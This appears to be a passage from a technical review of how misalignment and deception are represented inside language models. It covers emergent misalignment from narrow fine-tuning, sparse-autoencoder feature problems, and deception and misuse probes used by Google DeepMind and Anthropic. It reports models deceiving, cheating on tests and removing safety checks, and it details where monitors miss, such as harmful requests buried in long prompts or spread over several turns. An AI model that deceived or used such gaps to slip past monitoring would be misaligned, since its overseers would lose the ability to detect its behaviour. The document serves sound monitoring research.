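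The difference between models was even clearer when a direction was removed. An OLMo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The reported comparison doesn't include a random direction, so some of the increase could come from disrupting the model. The result is still strong evidence that no single direction works for every fine-tuned model.

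Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was stronger on prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models prompted to act evil showed no consistent pattern. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character that is equally active on all prompts, but a character that becomes more active on prompts similar to the training data would produce the same correlation.

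The way fine-tuned models describe themselves also varies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answers, taking the worst of ten |
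|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The six models may share a representation of harmful behavior without sharing a whole malicious character. If they had all adopted the same character, their self-descriptions should have changed together. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the researchers found that the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular within each model, but classifiers for either one worked across the fine-tuned models.

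A single misalignment rate can hide such differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For each behavior they computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The rate on the original eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but did not show which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior. In Gemma 4 31B, deception shifted by 0.425 and no other behavior shifted by more than 0.066. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, which enlarges its shift, because a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 0.33 while a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.11. All of these differences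 are also in behavior, and a single representation could produce different behavior depending on the prompt.

Other fine-tuned models misbehave only narrowly or change more mildly. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. It did become more likely to remove safety checks and to invent answers when it lacked the tools to find them. The toxic persona feature also became more active, so training on one fault can activate a shared feature without producing the full range of misbehavior. Hunter, writing on LessWrong in 2025, reported that models trained on helpful but profane answers became verbally aggressive but mostly remained informative.

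### How to test for merging

Testing whether a model merges human categories requires a direction derived from only one of them. An experimenter could take good and bad answers to the same medical questions, matched for length and tone, and compute the difference in mean activations between the two sets. They would then add that direction to the activations of a model that has had no harmful fine-tuning, and measure how often it writes insecure code or gives unethical advice. The test should also measure behavior that a merged category shouldn't affect, such as accuracy in arithmetic.

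Besides random directions of the same length, the controls should include random features that fine-tuning also changed and directions for unrelated properties such as writing style. A spillover score then compares the medical direction with a direction computed from code itself:

spillover = (effect of the medical direction on code − effect of controls on code) / (effect of the code direction on code − effect of controls on code)

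A spillover score near 1 means the medical direction changes code security about as much as the code direction does, and a score near 0 means it has no more effect than the controls. The same formula works for removal. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the insecure-code direction raised the medical model's misalignment by 10.8 percentage points, while removing the model's own direction lowered it by 3.2. If random directions had no effect, the score would be about −3.4, whereas a merged category predicts a positive score.

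| Effect of adding the medical direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More insecure code and unethical advice, with little effect from the controls | The model groups these faults together |
| Everything gets worse, including arithmetic, and random directions do the same | The intervention disrupts the model |
| Other advice gets worse but code does not | A shared format, or a category limited to advice |
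| Only medical advice gets worse | Separate representations |

To separate format from content, the experimenter should also compute directions from medical advice written as code and from insecure code explained as advice, and test each direction on both formats. The experimenter should then repeat the whole test from code to medicine, because transfer can be stronger one way than the other, as it was between safety refusals and refusals from lack of knowledge.

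## Finding the model's own categories without human labels

A difference-in-means direction can only capture a distinction that someone has labeled. To look for categories without labels, researchers collect activations from a large body of ordinary text, break them into recurring parts, and then work out what each part responds to. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers also used to find the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment.

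### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which researchers call a dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the features' directions back together:

f = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and W, c and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active by some positive amount. Each d is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and m is the number of features, usually far larger than the number of entries in h. Training minimizes

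loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favors the third direction, whether or not the model uses the first two to represent separate properties.

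A search without labels still relies on human assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a sparse autoencoder commits a researcher to the theory that features are linear and rarely active. Keeping only the k most active features adds the assumption that weakly active ones don't matter much.

The features come without names, so in the standard procedure a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label describing what they have in common. It then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such a label is based only on the text that activates the feature, not on how the feature affects the model's output.

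In 2024, Anthropic applied this approach to the middle of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. It reported features for sycophantic praise, security vulnerabilities and several aspects of deception. The security feature was active on both vulnerable code and abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. It would be a poor detector of insecure code, because it would also respond to advice on avoiding vulnerabilities.

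### Matching features to a human category

To find out whether a feature corresponds to a category such as deception, an experimenter counts how often it is active on labelled examples. Two figures summarize the counts:

precision = deceptive answers with the feature active / all answers with the feature active

recall = deceptive answers with the feature active / all deceptive answers

The experimenter then removes the feature and checks whether the behavior changes. Removal subtracts the feature's contribution, h′ = h − f_i d_i, and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The invented counts below are for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive:

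| Feature's label | Active on deceptive answers | Active on honest answers | Precision | Recall | Deceptive answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 65 |
| Fiction and role-play | 80 | 320 | 20% | 80% | 97 |
| Hidden financial losses | 25 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 82 |
| A random feature | 5 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 98 |

The fiction feature has the best recall, but removing it has about as little effect as removing a random feature, so it probably marks something that accompanies deception in this dataset. The false-claims feature is a better match on both tests, although it misses 40 deceptive answers. If 24 of those are answers about hidden losses, a rule that flags an answer when either feature is active will flag 84 deceptive answers and 20 honest ones, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%.

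Precision depends on how common deception is. The false-claims feature is active on 2.2% of honest answers, so if only 1% of answers were deceptive, its precision would fall from 75% to about 21%. Its recall would stay the same.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how it was set up. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a category with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. They took a large set of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, and compared the best feature for each letter with a linear probe. None of the autoencoders matched the probe. Those with few active features per token tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall. A "deception" feature with low recall may therefore reflect the sparsity setting more than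 a narrow concept in the model.

### Feature splitting and dictionary size

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one feature often splits into several. Anthropic's smallest dictionary, with about a million features, had one for San Francisco. The 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary had eleven. The model was the same in all three cases, so the number of features for a category doesn't show how many representations of it the model has. That includes deception, for which Anthropic found several features.

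Chanin and colleagues detected splitting by training a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each probe with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the letter L, adding a second feature raised the score sharply because one feature covered lowercase l and the other uppercase L. In the invented table, F1 rises from 0.67 for the false-claims feature alone to 0.82 after adding the hidden-losses feature, so by this test the two features belong to the same category.

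Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary gives a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

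To test whether a dictionary of features was complete, researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding a feature that resembled an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then counted twice, while adding one with no close counterpart tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's reconstruction was considerably worse on text containing that phrase. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in dictionary size, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, and there was no sign that even the largest was complete.

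To test whether features can be divided, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns leave out a lot. The study also covers only two small models. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each feature is a basic unit.

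Features combine because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer of them are active. Six features are enough to represent three colors and three shapes, but each colored shape then activates two of them. With nine features, one per combination, each colored shape activates only one. Similarly, a model with one direction for deception and separate directions for topics could yield one feature for deception about money and another for deception about health. An experimenter who only counted features would wrongly conclude that the model's representation of deception had split.

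Comparing feature directions can show whether two features for deception in different topics are related. If deception and topic contribute equally to each feature, and these components are all at right angles, the two features have a cosine of 0.5, while unrelated features would have a cosine near zero. A cosine of 0.5 therefore shows that the features are related, but the shared part could be a common style of writing rather than deception.

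Another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reports that two autoencoders can differ even when they are the same size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For a safety category, researchers would be prudent to vary the random starting weights as well, and to trust only the divisions that keep appearing.

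### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to detect than splitting, where the separate features are visible. In absorption, a general feature appears to cover a category, but a more specific feature activates instead in some cases.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word and a "starts with S" probe classified it correctly. Instead, a feature for the word "short" itself was active. The word feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing the word feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing only the part that didn't lie along the probe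 direction had no significant effect.

The arithmetic is the same as for combined features. Let p be the general direction and q the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the specific property never occurs without the general one. When both are present, two separate features each have an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (p + q)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss by leaving the general feature inactive whenever the specific property is present.

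In a simulation with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another did, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language model dictionaries they tested, and changing the dictionaries' size or sparsity did not remove it.

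Safety categories have this kind of hierarchy almost by definition, since every concealed trading loss is also a case of deception. A general deception feature could have excellent precision and still be inactive on an entire type of deception, especially if that type is common enough to have its own feature. Random spot checks would rarely reveal this. A better check is to train an ordinary probe on labelled examples, collect the cases the probe flags and the feature misses, and look for other features that are active on those cases and point partly along the probe direction. Absorption could also distort comparisons between kinds of refusal, because a refusal feature that seems to be missing from one kind may have merged with a more specific feature there.

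### When a label does not fit its feature

A feature can be a real and useful part of a model and still have the wrong label. Ronge and colleagues examined public feature dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, which contain about 32,000 features for each of 32 layers, with labels written by a language model. Some features behaved as their labels described. For example, one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

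Other labels failed in different ways:

| Label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Words containing "coff", including "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Any use of "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
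| Discussions of climate change | More than 96% of all tokens |

The "coff" feature groups coffee with coffins, a category no person would use, yet it passes both a reading test and an intervention test. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A likely explanation is that the model processes text in fragments, and "coff" is a fragment of both words. The feature also comes from layer 29, where the model is close to choosing its next token.

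Labels were also a poor guide to differences between features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. By their reported scores, the matching feature responded most strongly to its own list in only two of the five cases, compared with one expected by chance. Three features at different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in their activity and their effects on the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden multiple meanings and redundancy among features.

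Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand in one small model, so they can't tell how often labels fail, but their examples show what to check before relying on a feature labelled "deception". Such a feature might respond to the letters "lie", as in "lie down" or "belief", so the experimenter should test it on deception described without the usual words and on honest text that contains them. This is the four-cell design applied to a feature. The experimenter should also check the effect of steering at several strengths. When the researchers slightly strengthened a tennis feature, the sport the model named as its favorite changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at twice that strength.

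### Concept frustration

Accurate labels can also leave out a concept the model relies on. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose detecting missing concepts through contradictions among the ones people already have. In their example, a traveler believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. Diving into the ocean brings the traveler closer to both, which makes no sense until the traveler adds the concept of depth.

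The measure compares two directions for known concepts, q₁ and q₂, with a feature direction d from a sparse autoencoder. The similarity between two directions, written sim(a, b), is the Mahalanobis cosine with a matrix F in place of the covariance. To obtain F, the researchers train a small classifier on the task and average p(1 − p)ggᵀ over examples where it is unsure. Here p is the classifier's probability, and g records how much its score changes with each entry of the activation. Differences that don't matter for the task therefore get little weight. The three directions are frustrated when

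sign of sim(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of [sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d)]

In the flat-Earth case, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so the two factors are negative and their product is positive. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest absolute value of that product among the features that contradict the pair, or zero if none do.

The researchers tested the measure on two real tasks, each with three concepts already known to have contradictory correlations. The first task was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and emotional intensity. The second was telling gulls from terns in photographs, using white upper parts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. They trained one model that could reason only through the first two concepts and another that could use all three. Leaving out the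 third concept raised the average frustration score from 0.005 to 0.045 for sarcasm and from 0.006 to 0.068 for birds, while ordinary cosine similarity did not differ between the two models.

This is weak evidence that the measure could find a concept nobody knew about. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold, and it came from ten overlapping splits of one dataset. For sarcasm the typical difference was only 0.003, so a few splits produced most of the average gain. The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance because it fitted the contradictory pattern. In their simulations, the score averaged 0.037 when hidden concepts contradicted the known ones, 0.028 when they agreed and 0.016 when they were unrelated. A raised score may therefore mean only that some related concept is missing.

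The measure also depends on the classifier. If the classifier is linear, g is the same for every example and F is a multiple of ggᵀ. The similarity between two directions is then +1 if their dot products with g have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The sign of d appears twice in the product and cancels, so the two sides of the test always agree and the score is zero, whatever concept is missing. The method can therefore detect only contradictions that appear in how the classifier's sensitivity varies between examples.

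Parisini and colleagues did not test safety categories or chat models, but their method could be applied to a monitor that uses the concepts "agrees with the user" and "gives a true answer". In data where users are mostly wrong, agreeing with the user usually means giving a false answer, but a feature for the user's expertise might occur with both concepts. If that feature scored high, the developer would know to add expertise to the monitor's concepts.

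### Concepts with no human equivalent

Adding a missing concept is straightforward if people already have a word for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the harder case of "alien concepts", which matter to a model's computation but which people can't understand even with effort and good explanations. They conjecture that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no important concepts like this. In the strong version of the conjecture, humans can understand everything important to such a system's behavior, given enough time and suitable tools, while in the weak version they can understand most of it.

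They offer no argument that either version of the conjecture is true, and they leave others to define its key terms, such as the class of intelligences it covers. They argue instead that interpretability research presupposes the weak version, because a field that explains models to people can't succeed if most of what matters is beyond explanation. That is a reason to hope the conjecture is true, or to test it, but not evidence for it. Ronge and colleagues cite the opposite view from a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, who see no principled reason why features should be interpretable to people and think they may become less interpretable as models grow.

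A feature that nobody can label is poor evidence for or against the model sharing human concepts. It might represent an alien concept, but it might also be a combination produced by the sparsity penalty, a general feature that fails to fire where more specific features have absorbed it, or a feature that responds to a word fragment and was given a misleading description. A concept can also be easy to understand even if nobody has named it. The researchers who probed the Othello network did not think of "my piece" at first, but Othello players understand it immediately.

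*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that existing language doesn't capture. Deception researchers already do this on a small scale with terms like "instructed lie", which marks a distinction that the word "lie" leaves out and that probes turned out to be sensitive to.

One way to test a coined word is to teach it to the model and to people separately. The experimenter adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and trains only that token's vector until prompts containing the word produce answers with the target property. People then study examples with and without the property and try to sort new ones. If the model responds correctly to the word in new contexts and people sort accurately, both have learned something the word can refer to. If the word controls the model but people sort at chance, the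 concept may be alien to people, though a better explanation might still teach it to them.

Controlling the model with the new word would not be enough, because training a new vector may find a steering direction that produces the right answers without matching anything the model normally represents. The experimenter should check that the feature is also active when the property appears in ordinary text without the new word. It is also useful to compare the new word with a plain description in existing words, because the coined word is unnecessary if the description works equally well.

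## Building probes for a category that splits

A developer may need a monitor for a category, such as deception, that has several representations in a model. The developer can train one pooled probe on every known type, or train a separate probe for each type and raise an alarm whenever any of them fires. Other options are to combine a probe with a classifier that reads the text, or to monitor for a specific danger, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, instead of the named category.

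### Training one probe on many datasets

The case for a pooled probe goes back to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, trained on 41 of them and tested on the other eight, which covered three kinds of task absent from training. For Llama 2 7B, with 50% as chance, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy on the eight test datasets |
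|---|---|
| Probe trained only on TruthfulQA | 54.4% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Probe trained on the 41 datasets | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on the 41 datasets | 77.7% |
| Probe whose training also included the test datasets | 79.1% |

The variety of training data mattered more than the amount, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. The test tasks were new, so the results are better evidence of generalization than a pooled probe's score on the types it was trained on. But the gain over asking the model was less than five points, and accuracy ranged from 62.0% on a causal reasoning dataset to 80.7% on news summaries. The incorrect answers were wrong multiple-choice options, altered text or other models' output, so the study is more about detecting errors in text the model reads than about detecting the model's own lies.

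Diverse training has had less success with lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to a standard training set for lie detectors. They found that the types of lie in the training data substantially changed what a probe could detect. In a separate comparison of layers in Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, a logistic regression probe had these AUROCs:

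| Kind of lie | Layer at 20% of the model's depth | Layer at 66% | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

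The later layer was better for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third, so a pooled probe that reads only one layer loses performance on some kinds. The last column overstates the loss from transfer, because those probes read activations after a follow-up question that asked whether the response was deceptive. A more flexible probe that could use products of activation entries did not help, averaging 0.42 across the four kinds and two layers, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

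### False alarms when the behavior is rare

Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of the deceptive answers while flagging 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it catches 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flags 999 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of answers that are deceptive, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate.

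Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the same probe gives:

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Alarms per 100,000 answers | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 170 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 56 | 82% |

This probe has an AUROC of about 0.995, so a developer can still have to choose between many false alarms and many missed lies even when the AUROC is excellent. The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A precision of 8% may be acceptable if a person or another model reviews the answer, but it is far too low if the system blocks the answer automatically.

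### Combining several probes

If k probes make independent errors and each flags a share f of harmless cases, the share that at least one of them flags is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Ten probes that each flag 1% of harmless cases therefore flag 9.6% of them together. If 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 1% of their alarms would be correct. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each probe must flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless cases, which lowers recall from 90% to 70% in the table above. A single pooled probe that flags 1% of harmless cases would then be the better choice if it caught clearly more than 70% of every type. Matching 70% would not be enough, because a probe for one type sometimes catches another, which can raise the ten probes' combined recall above 70%.

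Real probes are often correlated, which reduces the number of separate false alarms. If the scores on harmless cases are normally distributed and every pair of probes has the same correlation, ten probes at 1% each give:

| Correlation between scores | Harmless cases flagged by at least one probe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.85 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

The 0.85 row matches the most closely correlated group of deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained. Another group, which included probes for bluffing, concealment and overt lies, had an average correlation of 0.53. These correlations come from honest and deceptive answers together, so they could differ on harmless answers alone. A developer should measure the combined false-alarm rate on harmless data instead of calculating it from the individual rates.

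Highly correlated probes also add little coverage. A developer with ten named types but only three distinct groups of probes could keep one probe per group. Three independent probes can each flag 0.33% of harmless cases for a combined rate of 1%, and the example probe's recall is 81% when it flags 0.33%. The number of probes should therefore match the number of distinct signals in the model, which may be much smaller than the number of named types.

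How the scores are combined also matters. An average of ten linear probes at one layer is still a single linear probe, so averaging is another way of building a pooled probe. Raising an alarm when any score is high is a different kind of rule, and it can catch a type whose high score the average would dilute. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialized probes but do not test this.

### Probes for a narrower danger

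Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published work on probes for their own products. These probes target categories of user misuse and do not try to detect lying by the model.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Their training data included both ordinary harmless prompts and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Because the category was narrow, security experts could write and label these questions. Listing everything that might be mistaken for deception would be much harder.

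Even this narrow category split by the form of the input. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then also tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of errors for two linear probes, for the probe the researchers selected, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it read the text and judged it:

| Input | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, peak score | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
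|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attack requests | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attack requests in long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attack requests over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: short security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
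| False alarms: security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The first probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a long prompt. If 200 tokens score +5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The second probe averages over the last few tokens at each position and reports the highest average. This detects the request, but like adding more probes, it creates more chances for a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If the windows were independent, keeping the prompt's false alarm rate at 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 9 million for each window.

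The selected probe gives some tokens in each ten-token window more weight than others, then takes the highest window score. It handled long prompts much better than the averaging probe but still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. Some test sets were small. The percentages for security conversations are consistent with only 61 examples, so the difference between 8.2% and 11.5% would be two conversations.

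Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of the long attack requests after training on shorter inputs and 1.3% after training on long ones. But training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive. Diverse training data helps only with the kinds of variation that developers can afford to include, so the design of the probe still matters.

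Google DeepMind's choice of threshold took the rarity of attacks into account. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, that choice would amount to treating one missed attack as being about as costly as 100 false alarms:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (5/50) × (999/1) ≈ 100

The developer can check whether this ratio is reasonable for the application. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same weights would imply a ratio of about 1,000.

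*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic trained on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, although the harmful part might be only a few sentences. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and, in training, gave the most weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. Without these changes, or with fewer layers, the probe missed more harmful exchanges. The full probe approached the performance of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

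### Letting a second classifier review the alarms

Both laboratories used the probe as a first stage and sent a small share of cases to a language model that reads the text. This makes a higher false-alarm rate acceptable, because most of the probe's mistakes only lead to some extra computation. Running the probe adds almost no computation, since the monitored model has already produced the activations.

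In Google DeepMind's version, the probe classifies prompts when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

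For escalated cases, Anthropic's version takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.05%.

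The combination worked partly because the two classifiers made different mistakes. On a set of attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. For a category that splits, adding a text classifier may therefore help more than adding another probe of the same kind.

Anthropic has also used narrower probes for cyber misuse. According to Cyber Security News, it developed six for the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fortune (2026) describes them as flagging potential misuse in real time. Anthropic warned that blocking traffic "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work" (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). The reports give no error rates for the six probes, so they do not show whether several narrow probes worked better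 than one.

### Reporting how well a probe works

An average score can hide failure on one type. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of attack requests in long prompts still had a weighted overall error of 3.5%, slightly lower than the 3.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text. A report on a probe should therefore give the recall and false-alarm rate for each type and show the worst type next to the average.

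Recall alone can be just as misleading. In the Mistral experiment, the logistic regression probe at the later layer caught 76% of the wrong answers to hazardous questions, although its AUROC was 0.31. For any threshold,

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − AUROC / recall

so the probe must have flagged at least about 59% of the honest answers too. Estimating a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless examples. If a probe flags none of n harmless examples, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless examples without a single alarm.

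The report should also include scores on types left out of training, and those types should cover formats as well as topics. The Google DeepMind researchers did not include the long prompts in their training data or in the validation data they used to set thresholds, so they could not see from the validation results that the averaging probe would fail on long prompts.

The experimenter should also choose the probe, layer and threshold before seeing the test results. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. Another version often did much better on the test data, but reporting its score would have exaggerated the performance a developer could expect. Choosing among starting points with the validation data lowered the error much less than changing the probe's design did.

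Both laboratories used the test data to make some of their choices. Google DeepMind produced its curves for the combined system by trying many thresholds on the test data, which the researchers consider unproblematic because they varied only one parameter. Cunningham and colleagues used the test set to choose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers. For the probe and the text classifier, equal weights did nearly as well, so the bias in that result is probably small.

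A probe also needs retesting after each round of post-training, because training can change the activations it reads, as Ying and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models suggests. The change can also make a probe more accurate. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether answers were correct, their probe's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% without retraining. Fine-tuning for that task may well make truth easier to read, so the result doesn't mean that an old probe will keep working after ordinary post-training. The retest should include harmless cases, since a shift in their scores can raise the false-alarm rate even if recall stays the same.

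### Whether to aim for a universal detector

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for a truth direction that works across tasks. They expect it to be clearer in more capable models, although they tested only three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Ying and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that detecting sycophantic lies reliably still requires training on examples of them.

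Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which kinds of deception matter most to them, build probes for those, and accept lower recall on the rest, rather than pursue a universal detector. This is sensible when the developer knows what to expect. But the original reason for wanting a deception detector was to catch lies nobody had anticipated, and probes for known types can't be relied on to catch those.

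A pooled probe is a reasonable aim for types in its training data, whether or not the model has one representation for them. Pooled probes mostly do poorly on types of deception left out of training, so there is little support for calling them universal. A developer could use a pooled probe with a low threshold as the first stage, add specialized probes for the types it misses most often, and have a text classifier review the alarms. The two laboratories' results make this design plausible, but they are for misuse, where a reader can often recognize the harm in the text. A text classifier would be less help with a lie that the transcript doesn't reveal.

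## Steering a category that splits

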